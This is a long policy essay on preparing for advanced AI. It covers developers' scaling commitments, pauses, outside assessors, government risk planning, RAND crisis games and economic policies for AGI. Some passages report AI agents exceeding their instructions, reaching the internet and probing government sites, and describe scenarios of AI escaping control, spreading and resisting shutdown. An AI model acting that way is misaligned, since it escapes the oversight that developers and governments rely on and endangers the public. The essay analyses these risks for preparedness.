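The biggest change before the February rewrite was probably in how much Anthropic expected to lose by keeping its promise, as in the example above. Earlier ignorance explains the rewrite much less well. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, "has not yet arisen". A company could guard against its own temptation to weaken a commitment by letting an outside body approve any change that lowers a safeguard. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting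 the trust, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

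Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold improvement a year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a double-speed year brings an 81-fold one. Anthropic adjusted this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stayed constant.

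In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its work by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In that version, Anthropic also acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they had not.

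In a broader assessment published that day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's main index of test results, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rate was just above or just below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, said the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

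On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

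Acting on expectation is more cautious than waiting for proof, because test results come after the research that produced them and a company that waits may respond too late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation unless they see the forecasts behind it. Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

The threshold also requires less of Anthropic than its name might suggest. The company plans ambitious security research, a central record of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review, none of which requires a pause. It might have to delay development if it had clear evidence of a significant lead over its rivals, but such a lead is hard to show when they are so close. In November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

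### What embedded assessors can do

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers could not check the evidence, but they knew it existed and that an outsider had seen it.

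The arrangement made Anthropic's disagreement with its assessors public twice in one year. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other groups, under which it, like Anthropic, can redact confidential information. Assessors at either company can make a broken promise more damaging by exposing it, but they cannot stop a model's training or release.

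### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has come closer than Anthropic to a public test of a promise to stop development. Under its 2025 framework, a "Critical" cyber capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might have such capabilities. An unreleased model had also reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and strengthened its safeguards. It also began rewriting its safety framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls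 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had clearly responded to the warning, but outsiders could hardly judge whether it had kept its commitment, because it was changing the framework at the same time.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause on 26 September, a day after OpenAI disclosed earlier incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it did not publish a measurable condition for resuming.

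The September pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop without its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that one would stop for long. If a year's pause costs $10 billion, as in the example, 12 days cost about $330 million. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had suspended new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. Pausing training may have freed some capacity for paying customers. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, which is a more lasting expense and perhaps better evidence of its intentions.

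OpenAI's rules are now more specific. In November it announced that it trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though the total delay also depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. A model must pass a review before OpenAI moves it from research to staff use, and another before release.

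OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The automatic stop is easier to enforce because engineers can test now whether it ends the job.

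### The AGI clause and the promise to help a rival

OpenAI also put a condition about AGI into contracts worth billions of dollars. Microsoft began investing in 2019 in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, except AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. This arrangement gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which required OpenAI's systems to be capable of producing about $100 billion in profit.

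In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032, even if those models were AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026, the companies removed the AGI condition from the revenue share too. OpenAI now pays it until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do.

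The AGI clause gave outsiders a role in deciding whether its condition had been met, which no developer's safety framework does. Still, the companies eventually replaced most of it with dates. The clause was so vague that using it might have led to a long legal dispute. The World Bank's pandemic bond had the opposite problem, a trigger so precise that the bond paid too late.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Some forecasters would say that Anthropic is near that point, but OpenAI would decide whether Anthropic was ahead, whether its values were acceptable and what kind of help to give. No contract backs the promise, so nobody outside OpenAI can enforce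 it. Since 2018, OpenAI has also taken on investors who expect it to win customers from Anthropic, and it continues to compete.

### Law and promises between rivals

Governments can make a company's promises legally binding, but the company still chooses much of what to promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. A separate document, its Preparedness Framework, covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. Separating the documents keeps the voluntary policies flexible, but it may also leave regulators unable to enforce the most demanding promises.

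Reciprocal promises could do more, because a developer loses much less by pausing when its rivals pause too. In September Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. OpenAI later proposed shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards worked before passing each of a series of capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

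Each company has therefore said, more or less, that it would slow down if the others did. They have not agreed on a threshold, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that cheated. Competition law may also make rivals wary of agreeing to delay products. Until they settle these terms, each can call for a joint pause with little risk of having to pause.

### Rehearsing the day after

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. They think the most likely incident is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams prepare for a range of scenarios, which are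 "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi describes this work as mostly preparation for a political defence. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to restrict AI after a disaster, and they concentrate on educating members beforehand. They do not expect new regulation to pass now, but want to influence the laws that politicians would propose then. Some of this could be useful, since legislators in a crisis will need technical advice. But the advice would come from companies that might have caused the crisis and would be trying to limit the consequences for themselves.

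Curi's account is about politics, so it does not show that the companies have neglected the practical response. OpenAI's halt system is part of that response, but it covers research jobs, not a model that criminals have already copied or an attack already spreading through a bank. An exercise for those cases would include the banks, power companies and government agencies that have to restore services, test who could shut off customers' access at night or over a weekend, and produce a list of repairs. OpenAI could show outsiders which kind of exercise it is running by publishing that list, with a name and a deadline for each item.

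## What have governments prepared for advanced AI?

If an AI system cut off a country's power or banking, its developer could try to shut the system down, but governments would have to restore services and protect the public. Governments can prepare for this at four levels: describing possible futures, deciding who will be in charge, acquiring the powers and resources to act, and rehearsing. Much of what governments have published describes possible futures, which takes few resources and commits nobody to anything.

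### Describing futures

Britain is a useful case because Mengesha and colleagues consider its AI policy by far the most advanced of any government's. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its 2023 AI scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. In its foreword and introduction, the office names no policy that changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scenarios affected any decision.

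The 2026 edition gives departments more precise instructions, listed in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials should find out where their plan fails in each scenario, decide what to measure to see which future is approaching, and check whether their own proposal makes any scenario more likely. They can also try "backcasting", choosing a desirable future for 2030 and working backwards to the steps it would require. A tax department that did all this would have a list of indicators to track and a list of measures to start now. Publishing either list would be good evidence that it had used the scenarios.

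Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025 for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives. They considered five scenarios for 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of the workshop, urges governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI within five years. It does not necessarily represent the views of the officials who attended.

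American intelligence agencies made AI a major theme of their annual threat assessment in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). An assessment like this can persuade officials that a danger deserves a plan, but it doesn't provide one.

### AI in Britain's risk register

Britain's emergency planning starts from a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department estimates the likelihood and impact and describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst form the risk could plausibly take. Planners then prepare for that case.

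The latest register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) links the update partly to AI's role in making cyberattacks more common and sophisticated. In February, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked about adding scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He replied that the 2025 register treated AI as a "chronic", or long-term, risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the science department's own register of AI risks does include loss of control.

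The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 long-term problems without giving probabilities. Its chapter on AI discusses fraud, biased decisions, disinformation, job losses and reduced income tax receipts, but not loss of control.

Critics say the national risk assessment neglects such dangers because of its rules. Mengesha and colleagues say that it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. In January 2023, a member of a House of Lords committee on risk planning similarly complained that the system was biased against unlikely risks with a high impact, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

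The two-year limit is at least partly out of date. The horizon is now two to five years, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). This range is still too short for a danger that might arrive in 2035, but it covers the dates that many AI developers now discuss.

The likelihood floor is probably not why AI is left out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, counting either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and people who study AI risks may overrate them. But 10 per cent over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, some 2,000 times the floor, so even much lower estimates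 would still be above it.

The more important obstacle is the decision to treat AI only as a chronic risk. AI may change the labour market over many years, but a model that copied itself onto rented servers and attacked the power grid would be a sudden emergency. The government could plan for both, as it already does with climate change, which it treats as a chronic risk while preparing for floods and heatwaves as emergencies. It is also reviewing its method and considering several scenarios for each risk. Changes are due from 2027, which would be a convenient time to add an AI emergency.

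### What the National Capabilities Assessment tested

The National Capabilities Assessment tests whether government could cope with the worst cases in its planning assumptions. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged their conclusions. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities fell short.

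Some of this work would help in an AI crisis. Hospitals need backup power in a blackout whether a storm or an AI system caused it. But the assessment was built around existing worst cases, so it probably did not test whether anyone could trace a runaway model or get a foreign cloud company to shut it down.

### Who would be in charge?

In Britain, the department that normally handles a subject also leads on its emergencies. The energy department, for example, leads on a national power cut, from assessing the risk to recovery. A minister said in June 2026 that the government had also written into its central doctrine that the Cabinet Office leads in the largest crises, so that every department would be clear about its own role (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Cabinet Office has finished the plans for individual catastrophic risks that it was writing in January 2025, according to the UK Government's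 update on the Covid-19 Inquiry.

Responsibility for an AI crisis is less clear. The government set up the AI Security Institute to understand the risks of the most advanced systems, and the science department keeps the AI risk register. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out which capabilities the departments would collectively need. If an AI system caused a blackout, the energy department would know how to restore power and the institute might understand the model. Someone would still need the authority to demand that the developer withdraw the model, possibly overnight and before anyone had proved that it was to blame.

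A different House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, found in November 2026 that Britain has dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them not linked to one another. Its report, *Are we ready?*, also criticises plans that assume one emergency at a time. The committee wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience (UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026)). That would make it clear who is responsible for handling an AI emergency, although the minister would still depend on specialists elsewhere.

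In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the US Congress required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, and study rivals' progress. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its remit is the armed forces, so a civilian emergency, such as an AI attack on banks, would need other agencies.

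China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan brings AI into ordinary emergency planning more directly than Britain's register does, though listing a risk does not show that anyone is able to respond to it.

### Powers over AI systems

A government can assign responsibility quickly, but the responsible official also needs legal powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. Ministers could probably use such regulations to disconnect a data centre in Britain, but not one in Virginia. No government has used these powers, even during Covid-19, so an AI crisis might be the first time they are used. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the act.

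The European Union has more direct powers over developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. Such an order would stop new customers from getting a dangerous model but would not remove copies criminals had already made.

European and Californian laws also require certain companies to report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on an authority that can trace and contain the incidents companies report. An agency gains very little time from a report if nobody there can interpret it.

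No international body has comparable powers. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Governments would still have to agree on what the overseers could inspect, the question that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

### Inside RAND's "day after" games

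The most detailed public record of people working through an AI crisis comes from RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a series of hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the security games, the players act as the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator plays the official who chairs their meeting. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

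An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options their imaginary staff have drafted, and agree on advice for the president. The scenario then advances, usually to a worse situation, and they repeat the process. Afterwards, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis. Note-takers record the judgements the discussion depended on, and the capabilities and response plans the players wished they had.

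RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth game were current or former officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

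In every game, the players' advice depended on who or what they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so acting on a wrong guess could ruin their chance of responding correctly. A few measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

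All four groups also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything else, but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need to know which systems were in use and reach their owners and manufacturers, some of them abroad. Two groups considered asking the public to help. Some players thought civilians might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

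RAND ran another scenario, "Two Moonshots", six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks for government support.

The players wanted to know whether these claims were true and whether being first would give a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many also suggested help for AI companies, such as capital, looser energy rules or access to secret government data, so the company asking for support would have gained a lot by persuading officials that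 it had reached AGI.

Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND also ran 26 games about an economic crisis and the effects on business and civil society, with players from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that in nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. This judgement is based on what players expected, not on tests of those tools. A labour department could check part of it by sending a million invented claims through its unemployment system.

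Some requests varied with the crisis. For a scenario about AI and biology, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists biological surveillance, early warning and monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads among the proposed capabilities. But in both the cyberattack and the race with China, players lacked a quick way to establish basic facts about an AI system. A government could start building that skill without knowing which crisis will come.

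### What a game can show

A game is most useful when it reveals a gap that officials can test afterwards. RAND's players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines. Officials can check this by listing the machines, their owners and the laws that apply, and then trying the procedure on a few. A game can also reveal confusion about who is responsible, for example if two agencies each expect the other to call the developer. RAND's format is less suited to finding such confusion because the players form one committee that advises the president, and nobody has to carry out the advice.

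Games cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers write the crisis. They also cannot show whether a shutdown would have worked. The players' choices are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, partly because analysts outnumbered officials in the Robot Insurgency games. A real cabinet would also have to deal with voters and allies while short of sleep.

The games' note-takers look for capabilities and plans that players want, including ones the discussion only implies, so a group would rarely appear to conclude that existing arrangements were enough. The four groups' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all received nearly the same facts and options. RAND's donors for this work included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long been concerned about AI risks. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

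Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the games as a growing body of evidence about "the human side of AGI policy". That is reasonable if it means evidence about how informed people argue when they have two hours and few facts. RAND has suggested a stronger test in which players repeat the same scenario with one of the capabilities they lacked, such as rapid attribution. If their decisions hardly changed, the capability would be a poor use of money.

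### Is general resilience enough?

Sceptics think governments should prepare for emergencies in general instead of writing plans for AGI. A 2021 Lords inquiry, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, made the broader case that because risks are increasingly unpredictable, government should spend less effort forecasting them individually and make the whole of society better able to respond. RAND's players unintentionally supported this view by favouring secure communications and backups for finance, food and health care. These would be useful in a war, a severe storm or an ordinary cyberattack, even if AGI never arrived.

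But backup generators would not help officials find out whose model is running on a hijacked server. AI specialists are concentrated in private companies, and a government that wants their help needs contracts, security clearances and some practice working with them. Parliaments usually take months to pass new powers. A working channel to China would also be hard to set up in the week between the two turns of RAND's game.

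The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that existing institutions could improvise part of the response to AI-enabled biological attacks and cyberattacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control over AI or to someone using AI to seize power. The ratings were tentative, but the result is plausible because governments have decades of experience with disease and hacking and almost none with an AI system that resists being switched off.

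The sceptics are probably right about most of the spending, since generators and spare hospital beds cost far more than a team of AI analysts. But AI still needs a few preparations of its own: people who can examine an unfamiliar model, legal power to get information from its developer, tested contacts at the main AI and cloud companies, and a channel to other governments. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, officials built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

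### Which levels are mostly empty?

Rehearsal by governments themselves is the least developed level of preparation. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises with other agencies and companies on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and used them to write a guide to sharing information. Neither exercise dealt with an AI system acting on its own. Britain plans a national exercise on home defence, and its organisers could include a runaway AI model at little extra cost.

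Governments also have few powers or resources for stopping an AI system, apart from the European Union's control over its own market. Countries that host few of the data centres will find this hardest to fix, because they would need help from the United States or from the company concerned. Governments have only partly assigned responsibility for AI emergencies, but that gap is the easiest to fill, because a prime minister could name a lead department within a week.

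## Which policies for life after the transition can be prepared now?

A lead department might manage an AI emergency for weeks or months, but conditions after the transition could last for decades, and early decisions about them may be hard to reverse. If AI does most paid work, someone has to decide who will own the AI, how people without wages will live and how much of the gains other countries will receive. Governments cannot settle all of this in advance, and some of it may be easier to decide later, with the help of better AI.

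### What to settle early and what to leave

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss an objection to preparing at all. According to this objection, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will either escape human control or do what people want. If it escapes, no other preparation will matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today.

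They accept this reasoning for some problems but make two exceptions. The first is for problems that will arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a politician or company head might use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence to prevent it. The second is for problems whose remedies are available only for a while.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the search for new drugs as an example of work that can wait. Suppose chemists starting now would find a useful drug in 2031, and AI would find the same drug in 2032. The early work then helps only the people who would have gone a year without treatment. But if AI can't find the drug until 2045, waiting delays treatment by 14 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation has little downside if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance. Postponing work, by contrast,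 does the most harm if the AI never arrives. A health ministry therefore shouldn't cut its drug research based on the argument that such work can wait.

Their example of a remedy with a deadline is an agreement between the United States and China to share power, which must be made before either wins a race to superintelligence, because the winner would have no reason to share. For now, neither country knows which of them would win, so each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything.

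The opportunity could disappear even before that. Suppose each government values a share *s* of the future at √*s*, so that the first few per cent matter most. A government that gives itself a chance *p* of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If both put their chances at 60 per cent, each needs only 36 per cent, so they can make a deal even though their estimates cannot both be right. If both put their chances at 80 per cent, each needs 64 per cent, so no division will satisfy both. Even if they agreed, the winner could break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible.

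Space law is an easier case. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change, but in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027. They based this mostly on what senior international civil servants had told them. They suggest rules on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. Governments have little to lose by agreeing to this now, when hardly anyone owns anything in space.

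### The DeepMind economists' eleven policies

In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), published shortly before, evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: how much agency and democratic power they give people, how well they protect people's welfare, whether they would last across different scenarios, and how feasible they are.

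A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures across futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. Suppose the full payment is £8,000 a year and falls by 50p for every pound earned. Someone with no earnings receives £8,000, someone who earns £10,000 receives £3,000, and payments stop once earnings reach £16,000. The cost rises automatically as more people lose work, so the government doesn't have to forecast how many will. But a clerk whose salary falls from £40,000 to £25,000 receives nothing, because £25,000 is still above the cutoff.

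American governments tested a guaranteed income between 1968 and 1982 and found that husbands cut their working hours by somewhat under a tenth and wives by more. That reduction is a drawback today, but it would matter much less in an economy where AI did most of the work.

Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute, which now hosts their essay, says its articles are not Google's official view. Even so, a developer gains if governments compensate displaced workers without limiting the pace of automation. The longer paper used an automated "multi-agent" method to assess the policies. If similar AI models made these assessments, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent economists would be.

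Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) independently compare four scenarios for the next 30 years in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* They also decline to assign probabilities and favour policies that are robust across scenarios. But their calculations show how hard these policies may be to pay for.

In Dynan and colleagues' most benign scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth outside farming and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt in 30 years is 136 per cent of GDP instead of 175 per cent. Of that 39-point improvement, 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from extra revenue. Existing pensions, for instance, rise with prices rather than with other people's incomes. Dynan and colleagues think politicians may let benefits keep up with incomes, which would remove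 much of the improvement.

That is a problem for any lasting payment to people without work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy if its amount stayed fixed. The paper suggests linking it to total output or to the stock of capital. But linking the payment to output removes the saving that improves the budget in the benign scenario, so a ministry planning one should not count on growth alone to pay for it.

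Neither kind of payment makes employers less eager to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a case in which each firm saves money by replacing staff, but all firms lose customers when those staff stop spending. Suppose ten firms could each save £20 million by automating, and each firm's layoffs would cost the ten £50 million in profit, split equally. Each firm bears only £5 million of the loss from its own layoffs, so it goes ahead. When all ten do the same, each saves £20 million and loses £50 million. In the model, retraining workers and giving them shares partly solve the problem, a basic income does not help, and only a tax on automation solves it completely. That result depends on the lost spending being large; if it is small, the tax mainly stops firms from buying useful tools.

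### Payments that start automatically

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a way to pay people early in a recession without waiting for Congress. The government would send everyone money when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.

Suppose the lowest average was 4.0 per cent and the last three monthly rates are 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7. They average 4.5 per cent, so the payments start. If the last rate were 4.6 instead, the average would be about 4.47 and the payments would not start.

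The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months, but it can give false alarms. In July 2024 the rise reached 0.53 points, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, and no recession followed. Under Sahm's proposal, the signal would have triggered payments costing about $200 billion, or 0.7 per cent of GDP, in the first year.

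It could also miss much of the damage that AI might do. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over 30 years. Even if that rise took only five years, at a steady 0.4 points a year, unemployment would never be half a point above its level 12 months earlier, so nobody would be paid.

In the United States, extended unemployment benefits depend partly on whether a state's unemployment rate is higher than in earlier years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states began to lose the benefits. Congress let states compare their rates with those of three earlier years instead of two, but most had still lost the benefits by 2012.

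People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. The next table follows 1,000 adults when 20 of them lose their jobs.

| | Before | All 20 look for work | All 20 stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 600 | 580 | 580 |
| Unemployed | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Share of adults employed | 60% | 58% | 58% |

The Sahm rule would respond only in the middle case, although the same number of people lose their wages in both. This matters in the harshest scenario, where the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, so most people who lose work are not counted as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work would respond to their job losses but not to ordinary retirement.

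Neither trigger would respond to lower pay or shorter hours. Imas, summarising a study with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment. A government could instead track the median earnings of all working-age adults, counting those without work as earning zero, and start payments if that figure fell 3 per cent in real terms over three years. This would cover lost jobs, lost hours and lower pay. A median is better than an average here because an average could rise even if only the highest earners gained. But a burst of inflation can also cut real pay, and sending everyone money then could push prices up further.

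Wage insurance needs no national trigger because it pays each worker part of the difference between an old wage and a new, lower one. If it covered half, the clerk whose salary fell by £15,000 would receive £7,500 a year. The United States offered something similar to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to $10,000 over two years, but Congress let the wider programme lapse in 2022. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence for wage insurance promising. Wage insurance would not help people who never find another job, or who keep their job on lower pay.

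AI Frontiers also cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows this pattern, Sahm's rule would detect more of the losses than it would in the slow scenarios. A government could therefore use her rule for sudden losses and a slower earnings measure for gradual ones.

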